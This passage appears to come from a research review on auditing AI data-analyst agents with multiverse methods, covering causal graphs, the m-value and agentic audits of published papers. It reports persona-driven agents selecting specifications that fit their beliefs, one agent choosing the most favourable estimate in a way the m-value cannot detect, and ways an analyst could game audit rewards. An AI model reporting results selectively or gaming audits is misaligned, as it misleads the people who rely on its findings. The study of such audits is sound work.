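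Another simulation shows that a pooled score can hide how much the estimate depends on the causal graph. The true effect was 0.5, and the analyst was unsure about the roles of two of the five controls, which gave four candidate graphs. Across all combinations of controls, every estimate had the right sign and 98.7% were significant, so an auditor would have given the claim an almost perfect score. Yet the average estimate was 0.50 under the correct graph and 0.39, 0.20 and 0.09 under the others.

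### Three multiverses sorted by graph

Okubo reanalysed two multiverses from earlier work by Muñoz and Young and added a third on union wages. The table compares all specifications with those valid under at least one graph Okubo was prepared to defend. The union estimates are in log points, where 0.10 means wages are about 10% higher.

| Claim | All specifications | Valid specifications |
|---|---|---|
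| Hurricanes with feminine names kill more people | 16, of which 12.5% significant | the same 16, with 0% to 25% significant depending on the graph |
| Job training raised participants' earnings | 1,296, of which 73% positive; mean −$124 | 24, all positive; mean $967 |
| Union coverage raises wages (595 workers, 1982) | 768, of which 78% positive; mean 0.076 | 16, all positive and significant; 0.066 to 0.106 depending on the graph |
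| Union jobs raise wages (534 workers, 1985) | 768, all positive and significant; mean 0.246 | 32, all positive and significant; 0.196 to 0.215 depending on the graph |

For the hurricanes, the causal graphs differed in how they treated two controls. Storms became less deadly over time and the pre-1979 ones all had female names, so the year may be a confounder. Property damage may result from weaker precautions, the proposed mediator. The effect was weak under all four combinations of these assumptions, so bad controls can't explain why the finding is fragile. Valid controls also don't guarantee that the rest of the model is good. Okubo found that models using damage in its original form predicted between 3.9 and 41 times as many deaths as occurred in the full sample.

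The job-training data come from an experiment in which the programme raised yearly earnings by $1,794 (95% confidence interval $554 to $3,035). The multiverse replaces the experiment's control group with 15,992 people from a general population survey. People who enter job training have often earned little beforehand, so a fair comparison must account for earlier earnings. Both graphs that Okubo defends require this, and the estimates from all 24 specifications valid under them fall inside the experiment's confidence interval. A third graph assumes that earlier earnings didn't affect who joined. Okubo found no account of the programme that supports this assumption, and the estimates from the 12 specifications that only this graph allows averaged a loss of $900.

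The dispute about union wages concerns occupation and industry. Both are confounders if workers choose their line of work first and this determines whether they have a union job, but mediators if having a union job influences the work they do later. In the 1982 data, union wages are about 10.8% higher if both are treated as confounders and about 7.4% higher if both are treated as mediators, and mixed versions give similar figures. Many of the specifications that made the finding look fragile adjusted for the type of job but left out schooling, a combination that no candidate graph allows. In the 1985 data, the finding looked completely robust across the full multiverse, but the average estimate was too high under every graph.

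Okubo considered one more graph for the union data, in which a worker's earlier occupation is a confounder and the current one is a mediator. The surveys recorded only the current occupation, so under this graph no set of controls is valid and the effect can't be estimated. The positive verdict on union wages therefore holds only if that graph is wrong. The other union graphs are also Okubo's hypotheses, drawn up after the data were published rather than taken from an established theory. The job-training case is stronger because an experiment provides an independent check.

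### The case for a very large multiverse

A drawback of selecting specifications this strictly is that few may remain. Ganslmeier and Vlandas tested 3.6 billion specifications across four topics in political science and found that many well-studied effects could change sign as well as lose significance. Auspurg replied that a justified specification shouldn't use an inferior estimation method, switch to a sample or measure that isn't equivalent, omit a confounder or adjust for something the treatment affects. Okubo reports that when Auspurg's rules were applied to one of the four topics, 1,152 of 92,160 specifications passed, or about 1%.

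Ganslmeier and Vlandas answered that "what counts as justified is itself heavily contested". Leaving out a variable can bias an estimate, as can including a bad one, and an auditor who narrows the set of specifications may remove the uncertainty that the analysis was meant to reveal. The chapter *The Many Worlds of Analysis* similarly argues that there may be one true model of how the data arose, but researchers almost never know it. A strict auditor who is confident but wrong could keep only biased specifications.

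A wide multiverse can also filter out claims that an analyst found by searching, which is close to what a developer would want from an audit reward. Okubo recounts a simulation by Muñoz and Young with 50 candidate variables and 100 observations. Selecting variables by significance gave a false-positive rate of 11.3%, and requiring the results to be robust across models reduced it to 4.4%.

Causal graphs also address only part of the problem. In Ganslmeier and Vlandas's study, the choice of sample and the measurement of the outcome mattered more than the choice of controls, and Okubo's graphs offer little guidance on either. It seems reasonable to be strict about controls, where an explicit causal argument is possible, and to allow more variation in samples and measures that are plausibly equivalent. Linde and colleagues recommend including a mix of decisions about data, measurement and statistical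 method. They warn against filling the multiverse with weak or near-identical specifications.

### A set that experts approve in advance

Another approach is to have people agree on the defensible options before any agent sees the question. *BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) did this for a benchmark of AI data analysts. It used 12 research questions with datasets from published work, including the question about referees and red cards. Eleven trained analysts worked on the questions independently and recorded every decision. GPT-4 suggested further options based on what the analysts had written. The analysts then judged each other's decisions and GPT-4's suggestions as justified or unjustified, and met to resolve disagreements. The final set contains 536 decisions.

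The analysts agreed 75% of the time about how to transform the data and 80% of the time about which concepts to include as variables. For the model's suggestions, agreement fell to 27% and 13%, and Gu and colleagues excluded many of them. Newer models may do better than GPT-4 did in 2024, but these figures are a reason to have someone check any options a language model adds.

BLADE compares an agent's decisions with the approved set but doesn't score the agent's conclusion. To turn it into an audit, a developer would have to combine the approved options into complete specifications, remove combinations that don't fit together, and run the rest. A considerable advantage is that the analyst being scored could not influence the set. A language model has to match each agent's code and descriptions to the approved decisions, and Gu and colleagues found it correct in 92% to 97% of the cases they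 checked, depending on the step.

The main drawback is the human labour required. Eleven experts produced sets for 12 datasets, while a training run might need thousands of different questions. Reusing the same 12 would let an analyst learn the approved answers. A fixed list also gives no credit for a valid analysis that none of the experts thought of. Because the experts worked towards consensus, the list may leave out a minority view that deserves its own multiverse, such as a rival theory about fatigue.

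### What the choice of set does to the reward

The job-training data show how a true claim can score poorly. In the simplest version of that multiverse, which varies only the controls, in 256 combinations, 51% of the estimates were positive. A reward based on sign consistency would give 0.51 to the claim that training raised earnings and 0.49 to the claim that it lowered them. An analyst trained on such scores would have almost no reason to prefer the answer that the experiment supports. It might also learn to avoid questions that many people have analyzed badly, since those have the most invalid alternatives to count.

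A false claim can score well if every specification has the same bias. Okubo tested this by adding an unmeasured confounder that none of the candidate graphs included. The estimates shifted under every graph, and those from the otherwise correct graph were too high by 0.20. The spread of the estimates didn't indicate a problem. If the true effect had been zero, a bias of that size could have produced a positive estimate in every specification and a perfect score for a false claim. Adding more specifications or graphs wouldn't help unless one of them accounted for the missing confounder.

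A reward could use the graphs by calculating a separate audit score for each. An analyst could then earn full credit for a conditional claim, such as "union coverage raises wages by about 7% if it also affects which jobs people do, and by about 11% if it doesn't". For an unconditional claim, the auditor could use the lowest score under any defensible graph. The analyst should also earn credit for saying so when the data can't identify the effect, as under the graph with two measures of occupation.

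Someone would still have to supply the graphs. Okubo asks for a citation or an explicit argument for every disputed arrow, and wants the set to include the least favourable graph that a critic could defend. Okubo also suggests registering the graphs before any estimation. For an AI analyst, this would mean the auditor fixes the graphs before the analyst sees the data. Otherwise the analyst could search for the causal story that gives its claim the best score, much as it could previously search for the best specification.

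## Sampling the alternatives with AI agents: the m-value

With causal graphs and expert panels, people must decide what goes into the multiverse. An auditor can also get the alternatives by running many AI agents on the same question and keeping every defensible specification they try. The auditor can then score a claim by where it falls among the results. A research team proposed this in July 2026, after an experiment on whether an agent's stated beliefs affect its findings.

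### Agents with opposing beliefs

The experimenters chose four questions: how immigration affects public support for welfare, how coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether gut bacteria are linked to body mass index. Each question came with one dataset. The immigration dataset combined an international survey of about 152,000 people, conducted between 1985 and 2016, with figures on immigration to their countries.

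For each question, the experimenters wrote two opposing personas, which were short descriptions of a scientist's beliefs, and placed them in the agents' instructions. One immigration persona described a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and believed that immigration undermines support for redistribution. The other described a scientist who wanted looser laws and believed that immigration may increase support for social programmes. Both personas ended with the same request to analyse the data rigorously, and neither specified a result to find. But the instructions reminded the agent of its perspective at the start of every round.

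Twenty agents worked under each persona, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and could see its earlier results. Its instructions were to vary the outcome, the measure of exposure, the statistical method, the sample, the time period, the construction of variables and the controls. After the tenth round, it picked one of its 100 models as its main finding. Across the four questions, 160 agents fitted about 16,000 models and reported 160 of them as main findings.

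The agents' reported findings tended to match their personas and often contradicted each other. On the immigration question, the agents could also be compared with 42 human research teams that had analysed the same survey. George Borjas and Nate Breznau had compared those teams' results with the teams' prior beliefs. The gap between the two groups of agents was 72% as large as the gap between the two groups of human teams. The agents differed only in their persona, while the human teams could have differed in training as well as belief.

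The experimenters also shuffled the immigration figures among the roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year, which broke any real link with welfare attitudes. A gap of 0.008 between the personas remained. On the scale the agents used, that is a difference of 0.8 percentage points in support for each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. Specifications give different results by chance even when there is no real link, so an agent with 100 of them can usually find one that suits its persona.

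A gap also remained when every agent had to estimate the same quantity, the effect of the immigrant share of the population on a combined welfare score. So the agents' freedom to choose what to measure can't explain the whole gap.

### Exploration, selection and review

An agent can favour its persona while it explores, by trying more specifications whose results suit that persona, or when it selects the one to report. The experimenters separated the two by averaging the estimates in each round. If the gap widened from round 1 to round 10, they attributed the increase to exploration. If it widened further between the round 10 average and the reported findings, they attributed that increase to selection. A gap already present in round 1 counts as neither.

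The logs from the immigration question show that the more an option favoured positive estimates, the more the pro-immigration agents tended to use it as they explored (a rank correlation of 0.72). For example, an analyst can measure immigration as a stock (the share of the population born abroad) or as a flow (the rate of net migration). With the other choices held constant, using a stock cut the odds of a positive estimate to about a ninth, while using a flow multiplied them by 5.3. The odds of using a flow were 2.2 times as high for the pro-immigration agents as for the anti-immigration agents.

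These choices left few signs of error in the finished reports. A reviewing agent with a different underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, passed 86% of them. The experimenters also gave ten reports from each question to people with doctoral-level training in statistics, with three reviewers per report, and a majority of each report's reviewers passed 78% of these reports. Reviewers were told to pass an analysis if "a competent applied researcher could defend" it. They saw a summary of one specification and none of the other 99, so they could not detect selection. Another agent had already repaired faulty standard errors and p-values in the reports, so the pass rates are for corrected work.

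### How the m-value works

The m-value is the probability that a defensible analysis, drawn from a stated distribution, gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one. It is like a p-value, except that the data stay fixed and the analysis varies, rather than the other way around.

Let t₀ be the reported result, such as an estimate or a z-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error). Let T be the result of a specification drawn at random from the reference distribution. Then:

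m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}

The formula takes the share of specifications with results at or below the reported one and the share with results at or above it, then doubles the smaller share. Doubling makes the scale comparable to a two-sided p-value. If the reported specification were a random draw from the distribution, its rank would be equally likely to fall anywhere, so m would be below 0.05 about 5% of the time.

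The invented vitamin D table can serve as a small reference distribution. Sorted from the strongest evidence of fewer symptoms to the one result that points towards more, its eight rows run 1, 2, 5, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8. Only row 1 itself is at least as extreme as row 1, so its m-value is 2 × 1/8 = 0.25. Row 8 also gets 0.25. Rows 3 and 4, in the middle, both get 1, although one is significant and the other isn't. The survival rate gave every report of fewer symptoms the same 0.50 because it scores the direction claimed. The m-value scores the particular result, so it distinguishes an analyst who reports row 1 from one who reports row 3.

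A real audit needs far more than eight specifications. The experimenters call their way of getting them the Agentic Bootstrap, and it has five steps:

1. A language model reads the question and a description of the data and writes personas with opposing beliefs, plus a neutral one with no stated belief.
2. Several agents run under each persona. The immigration audit used 20 for each of three personas, with 100 specifications per agent, or about 6,000 in all.
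3. The software logs every specification, including those the agent would have discarded.
4. Other agents critique, revise and review each logged specification. In the immigration audit, 4,392 survived.
5. The auditor finds the reported result among the survivors, counts those at least as far out on the nearer side, divides by the total and doubles the answer.

Suppose 66 of the 4,392 specifications are at least as far out in the tail as the claim. The m-value is then 2 × 66/4,392, or about 0.03. If the specifications were independent, the standard error would be about 0.004. But each agent revised its earlier models, so specifications from the same run resemble one another. The average run contributed about 73 surviving specifications, so a single unusual run could have produced all 66. The experimenters therefore calculate uncertainty by resampling whole runs.

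One human team's analysis did get an m-value of 0.03. The team reported a very strong negative effect, with a z-statistic of −12.2 and a p-value of practically zero. Only about 1.5% of the agents' specifications produced a result as strongly negative.

### Scoring the human teams

The immigration audit showed that the data alone do little to settle the question. The middle 95% of the agents' z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned 0.040, about 2.8 times the average width of a single analysis's 95% confidence interval. The median estimate was close to zero, at −0.0017, and 71% of the estimates were negative.

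The interval mixes several sources of disagreement. Stocks and flows could reasonably count as different questions. So could comparing countries with one another and following each country over time, a choice that also shifted the sign. As with the penguins, a pooled distribution doesn't show which question a result answers. A statistical model could still predict an estimate's sign well from the specification's description alone. Given two random specifications, one with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, it would rank the positive one higher about 92% of the time.

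The experimenters calculated m-values for 897 specifications that the 42 human teams had reported. If these had been random draws from the agents' distribution, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05 and 1% below 0.01. The actual figures were 13.5% and 1.8%. Among significant human results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results.

The experimenters regard this excess as consistent with substantial selective reporting, but the human and AI distributions could also differ for other reasons. About 20% of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that the agents never produced. The human teams also reported about 21 specifications each on average, so these are not 42 headline findings, each picked from a long search. The comparison with the agents' significant results accounts for the tendency of significant results to be more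 extreme, but not for differences in method.

To check whether the scores depended on the model, the experimenters rebuilt the distribution with GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex software. The human m-values kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93). The two versions also agreed 93% of the time on whether m was below 0.05, but a distribution that never put m below 0.05 would have agreed 86.5% of the time.

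The audit's 60 runs cost about $100 in total, or about $1.68 per run and 1.6 cents per specification. The same distribution can score every claim about that question and dataset, so a training run could reuse it across an analyst's many attempts at the same task.

### What the m-value would pay for

Used as a reward, the m-value would discourage an analyst from picking its most striking result. A specification reported at random would score about 0.5 on average. The score would fall towards 0 if the analyst searched for an extreme result, and approach 1 if it reported the median of a broad search. The analyst would still gain from running many specifications, but it would use them to find the middle of the distribution.

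A result near the middle of the specifications' results gets the same m-value whether or not the effect exists. Suppose one dataset has no effect, and the specifications' z-statistics are spread evenly from −2 to 2. An analyst that reports 0.1 gets an m-value of 0.95. In another dataset the effect is strong, and the z-statistics are spread evenly from 8 to 12. An analyst that reports 11.9 gets 0.05, even though every specification also shows an effect with the same sign.

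Unlike the survival rate, the m-value can reward an honest claim of no effect. An analyst that looks for an effect, finds a typical null result and reports it earns nearly full credit. But the analyst would have no reason to prefer answerable questions, or datasets large enough to answer them, because it can also earn credit by reporting a result near the median for a small, noisy dataset.

Rewarding typical results also discourages better methods that few analysts use. Most of the job-training specifications had invalid controls, so an analyst that adjusted properly for earlier earnings could have produced an estimate in the tail of the distribution and received a low score. The reviewing agent would have to remove most of the faulty specifications to prevent this, but the 86% pass rate suggests that it removes only a few.

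A pass mark that accepts any claim with an m-value above 0.05 puts less pressure on analysts to conform, but it can also accept contradictory claims when the interval is wide. On the immigration question, any z-statistic between −5.3 and 2.9 would pass, so one agent could claim that immigration significantly reduces support for welfare and another that it significantly increases it.

The experimenters don't propose using the m-value alone. They read it together with the p-value, which gives four verdicts:

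| | m is not small | m is small |
|---|---|---|
| **p is small** | robust signal | analysis-fragile |
| **p is not small** | no effect | inconsistent |

This partly solves the problem of typical claims. The result of 0.1 in the dataset without an effect would get the label "no effect", and the result of 10 in the dataset with a strong effect would get the label "robust signal". A developer could reward accurate verdicts, so that an analyst would get no reward for presenting a typical null result as a discovery.

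The joint reading still classifies some results oddly when the interval is wide. With a cut-off of 0.05 for both numbers, immigration estimates with z-statistics of −4 and 2.5 both count as robust signals, because each is significant and lies inside the interval, even though they point in opposite directions. Checking sign consistency would reveal the conflict, since 71% of the specifications agree with the negative claim and at most 29% with the positive one. "No effect" is also too strong a conclusion when a small sample is the reason p is large.

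### Who decides what is typical

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, object that the m-value depends on which agents the auditor runs. If the auditor adds an extremely anti-immigration persona, more of the reference distribution will be strongly negative. A negative claim that looked extreme may then look ordinary, although neither the claim nor the data has changed. They add that a small m-value shows that a result is unusual among the sampled analyses, but not whether it is good evidence against its own null hypothesis.

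The experimenters accept much of this. They define the m-value relative to a declared distribution and say that anyone reporting one should also disclose the personas, prompts, model and review rules behind it. They acknowledge that a repeat audit may give a different m-value, and that exact replication becomes harder as developers update their models. Their main evidence that the dependence is tolerable is that the distributions built with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agree closely.

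Opposing personas may do little to widen the reference distribution when the agents run on newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues reran the immigration experiment with the original prompts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they got much the same result as before. Among the runs that passed review, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one. With two later models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in its persona's direction. If opposing personas no longer lead agents to different analyses, a claim could look more extreme simply because the auditor had switched to a newer model.

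The rerun also turned up errors in the published materials. The experimenters' released data file matched some respondents to the wrong country and had the wrong survey questions in some outcome columns. The original text gave the difference between the two personas' average z-statistics as −5.7, but the values plotted in a supplementary figure gave −4.2. Gunsilius and colleagues got −4.5 with the original model on a corrected file and −3.8 on the faulty one. They suspect that the experimenters introduced the data errors while preparing the file for release, and the persona effect in Claude Sonnet 4.6 doesn't seem to depend on those errors. No one has checked the human teams' m-values in this way.

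An agent can also select an analysis for its result and still get an ordinary m-value. Gunsilius and colleagues asked GPT-6-Luna, on behalf of a pro-immigration think tank, for the most compelling finding in the same survey. The agent tried six welfare outcomes and reported the one with "the clearest negative estimate" (p = 0.012). Of 811 analyses from 60 other runs, about 12% were at least as negative, which gave an m-value of 0.23. But by rerunning the agent on parts of the data, they estimated a selection multiplier of 2.42, meaning the agent picked this analysis 2.42 times as often when its result looked favourable as it did overall. The m-value compares a claim with other analyses of the same data, so it can't be used to detect a search that ends in a common result.

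### How narrow the agents' choices can be

Agents may also miss analyses that human researchers regularly use. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, compared 158 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 164 human finance teams. The human teams had tested six hypotheses about trends in a European futures market, using records of 720 million trades. The AI runs got the same instructions and a description of the data. The table shows some of the choices they made when testing whether the market had become more or less efficient.

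| Choice | Human teams | AI runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a straight-line trend to the efficiency measure | 36% | 100% |
| Average its relative changes instead | 58% | 0% |
| Remove or cap outliers | 34% | 0% |
| Drop the opening or closing period of the trading day | 24% | 0% |
| Analyse the data day by day | 32% | 1% |
| Analyse the data year by year | 45% | 75% |

All 158 runs chose the same trend model for this hypothesis, and did so again for a simpler one about clients' share of trading volume. The runs varied more than the human teams on whether to measure volume in euros or contracts, splitting almost evenly where 70% of the human teams used contracts. But their choices at different forks were more often linked than the human teams' were, which further reduced the number of distinct paths. Their estimates were usually less spread out too, with a smaller range between the 10th and 90th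 percentiles than the human teams' for five of the six hypotheses. On more complex hypotheses, the median estimate also tended to shift away from the human teams' median.

These differences could have a large effect on m-values. Huang and colleagues matched each team's and each run's choices to a path in a shared multiverse and used that path's estimate. For clients' share of volume, every AI path gave a decline of between 3.7% and 3.8% a year, while the median human path gave 3.3%. If the AI paths were the reference distribution, at least half of the human estimates would lie outside it and have an m-value of zero, even though many would differ from the AI estimates by less than half a percentage point. The m-value depends on rank, so when the agents all do the same thing, even a trivial difference can produce an extreme m-value.

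AI and human analysts disagreed more on market efficiency. The median AI path showed a rise of 3.5% a year, and the median human path showed a fall of 4.8%. The median human estimate would have an m-value below 0.2, and at least a quarter of the human estimates would have an m-value of zero. An auditor could easily mistake this disagreement for selective reporting. The same kind of disagreement might explain some of the human teams' low m-values on immigration.

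The human spread isn't always worth copying. Huang and colleagues note that many of the extreme human results came from averaging daily relative changes and compounding them over a year, which gives estimates that are too low. The AI runs never used that method, so they avoided the bias. Huang and colleagues therefore treat their "AI errors" as departures from human practice, without claiming that the humans were right.

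The Agentic Bootstrap is also designed to avoid some of this narrowness. Its agents work directly with the data and have to vary seven kinds of choice over 100 specifications. GPT-5.2 had no such instruction, and it wrote its code from a description of the data because the trading records were confidential. Without seeing the outliers, it had less reason to remove them. But the instruction to vary creates another problem. The reference distribution is supposed to represent the analyses that an analyst might choose, while the agents' logs contain whatever they tried in order to fill ten rounds. An unusual model from round 9 counts as much as the first one the agent thought of.

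Huang and colleagues repeated their test with three other OpenAI models and found similar paths, so a second model may agree with the first because both omit the same options. A stronger check would be to compare the sampled specifications with those of human analysts at each fork, and to run more agents with explicit instructions to use the missing options. An auditor could also list the forks and run every combination, which would include every listed option even if no agent would choose it unprompted.

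## Listing and vetting the alternatives: an agent audit of ten published papers

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Ruijiang Gao and Steven Chong Xiao built an auditor in which one AI agent lists the analytic choices behind a published paper, another decides which options are defensible, and a program runs the combinations. They call the method agentic multiverse analysis. They tried it on ten papers from a leading management journal, giving each paper a survival rate.

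### The pilot with 150 agents

They chose this design after a pilot in which independent agents found the alternatives. Gao and Xiao had already described the pilot in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (2026). It follows the design of *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2024), the study of 164 human finance teams that Huang and colleagues compared with GPT-5.2.

The pilot used 150 agents running in Claude Code, 100 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6. Each got ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and had to estimate six yearly trends, such as the change in trading volume. Gao and Xiao isolated the agents from one another because some agents had copied others' output in trial runs.

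A few forks produced much of the disagreement. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be true if share prices rose. This fork explained 95% of the variance among the 150 volume estimates, all of which were significant. On market efficiency, some agents used autocorrelation, which measures how well one price change predicts the next. Those that ignored its sign found a median rise of 1.6% a year, while those that kept the sign found a fall of 0.6%.

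The agents' choices depended heavily on which model they ran on. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while all the Opus agents used variance ratios, another standard method. In a smaller run with OpenAI's Codex, 34 of 35 agents measured trading volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. All 150 Claude agents also fitted a trend line, as GPT-5.2 had. The instructions may have encouraged this by asking for an average change per year.

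Gao and Xiao then tested whether peer review would bring the agents' estimates closer together. Two other agents criticised each report, and the agent that wrote it then revised it. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the estimates) changed by less than 11% for every trend. Across all six trends, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away. *Nonstandard Errors* found that peer review did reduce the spread among the human teams.

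In the last stage, each agent saw the five highest-rated reports. Among agents that converged on the same type of measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99%, but they seem to have converged by imitation. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. A good argument for one measure should have moved most agents in the same direction. Agreement among agents that have read each other's work is therefore weak evidence that their answer is correct.

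The pilot also wasted effort because many agents rediscovered the same forks. Gao and Xiao concluded that one capable agent could list the options directly if a different agent judged them.

### How the audit works

The audit starts with a paper's data and code. An agent records the paper's main claim and the estimates that support it, and a person checks this record. Another agent then reproduces those estimates. The audit stops if any estimate is off by more than 15%, but the estimates matched almost exactly for all ten papers.

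Reproduction is much harder without the original data. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, by the same two researchers, covers 324 papers. The agents had to rebuild the data for most of them and reproduced only 42% of the main estimates behind claims of a positive or negative effect. This study counts a specification as supporting a claim if it has the claimed sign and p below 0.10. On average, 41% of the specifications supported a claim when the agents had reproduced its main estimate, compared with 14% when they hadn't. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect errors in the rebuilt data. An AI analyst could avoid most of this problem by submitting its data and code with its report.

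After reproducing the estimates, the auditor lists the forks. The listing agent must include options it suspects are wrong and name the variable or file each option would use. It found 138 to 266 options per paper, at 10 to 28 forks.

A separate agent vets each option against a written rubric based on Simonsohn and colleagues' three conditions for including a specification. The rubric names some common errors, such as adjusting for something the treatment affects or calculating standard errors for units smaller than those that received the treatment. If a state law affects every firm in a state, a thousand firms there don't provide a thousand independent tests of the law, so standard errors should be clustered by state. Options that change the estimand stay on record but don't count towards the survival rate.

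Across the ten papers, the vetting agents rated 952 of 1,857 options valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. They applied the same standard to the original researchers' choices, and in three papers they rejected a choice behind the headline result. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a system for examining forks across many agents' analyses, also rates each option separately. A pass or fail for a whole analysis doesn't show which option caused the problem or how often that option appears elsewhere.

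The vetting agent then selects the four to eight forks it considers most important. It combines their valid options, along with some questionable options, and fixes every other fork at a default. This usually gives 100 to 250 specifications for each research design in a paper. The agent must choose the significance test before anyone has run an alternative specification, so it can't pick a test that gives a preferred result.

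Another agent writes and runs the program, and a reviewer checks the code and recalculates three randomly chosen specifications. The reviewers recorded five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and 41 other major problems. One agent had labelled an invalid procedure a randomization test. Another had built a placebo test that picked up the real effect, although a placebo test should find no effect. Both errors would have produced plausible numbers. The other agents had to fix or rebut every major finding before the audit could report results.

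The audits cost $28 to $96 per paper, with a median of $56. They took a median of 3.2 hours of active agent time.

### Scores for the ten papers

The audit reports sign consistency and the survival rate, using the significance test that the vetting agent chose in advance. It also reports each fork's invalidation rate:

invalidation rate = highest survival rate among the fork's options − lowest survival rate among them

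In the invented vitamin D table, three of the four specifications with survey weights support the claim, compared with one of the four without them. The survival rates are 75% and 25%, so the fork's invalidation rate is 50 percentage points. The other two forks have the same rate. A 50-point rate means little with so few specifications. If the four significant results were scattered among the eight rows at random, any given fork would have an invalidation rate of at least 50 points about half the time.

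Larger multiverses reduce this problem. The typical paper examined in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* had 192 specifications. Each paper's most influential fork changed the share of supporting specifications by a median of 23 percentage points, compared with 7 when the researchers shuffled the option labels.

The table gives the results for the ten management papers, which Gao and Xiao kept anonymous. The last column shows the issue they considered decisive for each paper. This issue can be a test or check that the auditor applied to every specification, so it isn't always the fork with the largest invalidation rate.

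| Paper | Specifications | Sign consistency | Survival rate | Largest invalidation rate | Decisive issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | 56 points | Choice of controls |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | 26 points | Clustering of standard errors |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | 19 points | Clustering of standard errors |
| D, first outcome | 96 | 99% | 78% | 31 points | Use of a selected subsample |
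| D, second outcome | 96 | 40% | 7% | 15 points | Use of a selected subsample |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | none | Already-treated units as a comparison |
| F, main analysis | 96 | 100% | 67% | 67 points | Issue lies in the second analysis |
| F, second analysis | 74 | 68% | 20% | 35 points | How the model represents the treatment |
| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | 35 points | Data cleaning and significance test |
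| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | none | Significance test |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | 36 points | Control for earlier trends |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | 93 points | Failed placebo test |

Gao and Xiao picked three of the papers while building the system, drew five at random and chose two because of their topics. The survival rates therefore don't estimate how robust the journal's papers are in general.

Many of the claims kept their direction but lost significance. The median estimate among specifications measured on the same scale was 1.27 times the published one for Paper C. But the original researchers had clustered their standard errors at too fine a level, and correcting this raised the p-value of their own specification from below 0.001 to 0.150. Paper G was closer to the 0.05 threshold. The auditor found a problem with the sample and tried several ways to fix it, which gave p-values from 0.051 to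 0.098.

The survival rate can also leave out a paper's best evidence. Paper B used two research designs, and the multiverse covered only the main one, in which 9% of specifications survived. The other design supported the claim in nearly every version the paper reported.

### Paper A: the same direction every time

Paper A compared outcomes just before and just after a policy changed on a single date. The 216 specifications varied the sample, the outcome definition, the time window and how the model fitted trends on either side of the date. Every estimate was positive, and checks showed no sign that the policy had changed who entered the sample.

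After removing duplicates, the auditor had 191 distinct estimates, of which 58 (30%) were significant. Significance depended mainly on the definition of the outcome. With the published definition, 58% of the estimates were significant, compared with 2% with the alternative. This difference is the 56-point invalidation rate in the table.

The auditor also ran a joint test of the kind Simonsohn and colleagues proposed, recalculating the curve as if the policy had changed on each of 172 other dates. The real curve's median estimate was unusually high by comparison (p = 0.035), but this result depended on the choice of false dates. In the first version, many of them were so close to the real date that their time windows included it, and p was 0.09. The auditor switched to dates farther away after the code reviewer objected.

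The audit also found that the published effect was probably too large. Some of the controls were measured after the policy change, and two of them jumped on the date of the change. Without those controls, the median estimate was half the published one. An analyst would get the same survival rate for claiming the published estimate or the smaller one.

### Paper E: a result that came from the comparison group

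Paper E used difference-in-differences to study a policy that different places adopted at different times. This method compares the change in places that adopt a policy with the change in places that don't. When adoption is staggered, the standard regression also compares later adopters with places that had already adopted the policy.

This can reverse the result. Suppose a policy raises an outcome by 2 points in its first year and by a further 3 in its second. Comparing this year's change in a place that has just adopted the policy with the change in a place that adopted it last year gives an estimated effect of 2 − 3 = −1, even though the policy helped both.

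The auditor traced Paper E's published estimate entirely to comparisons with places that had already adopted the policy. After it excluded those comparisons from the multiverse, 108 estimates remained. Of these, 24 had the published sign and 84 had the opposite sign. Only one of the 108 was significant, and it had the opposite sign. This leaves the published claim without support, but it isn't good evidence for the opposite claim either.

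Here the auditor had a well-established statistical reason to exclude the original method. Choosing among the replacements can be harder. For one paper in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, the vetting agent rejected the standard regression on similar grounds and accepted three newer methods. The share of specifications supporting the claim was 100% with one method, 81% with another and 2% with the third. An auditor that used only one of these methods could have given the claim any of those scores.

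### Paper J: a high score and a failed placebo test

Paper J compared units that took some action with a reweighted group of units that didn't. Of its 192 specifications, 91 (47%) were significant in the published direction, a higher survival rate than Paper A's.

The auditor then ran a placebo test on an outcome from before the action, which the action couldn't have affected. A valid comparison should show no effect, but 90 of the 91 surviving specifications showed one, which suggests that the two groups already differed. The original analysis also put nearly all of the comparison group's weight on a single observation.

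Half of the specifications instead compared each unit with itself over time. This design did much better on the placebo test and gave an estimate close to zero on the repaired sample (p = 0.76). Only one of these 96 specifications survived, while 90 of the 96 that used the original type of comparison did. If only specifications that passed the placebo test counted as support, Paper J's score would drop from 0.47 to 1/192, or about 0.005.

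A developer could build such checks into the reward. The vetting agent can already require a placebo test, but the test's result doesn't affect the survival rate. Someone would have to decide which tests each claim must pass, and a weak placebo test could miss a real problem.

### What the original researchers had written

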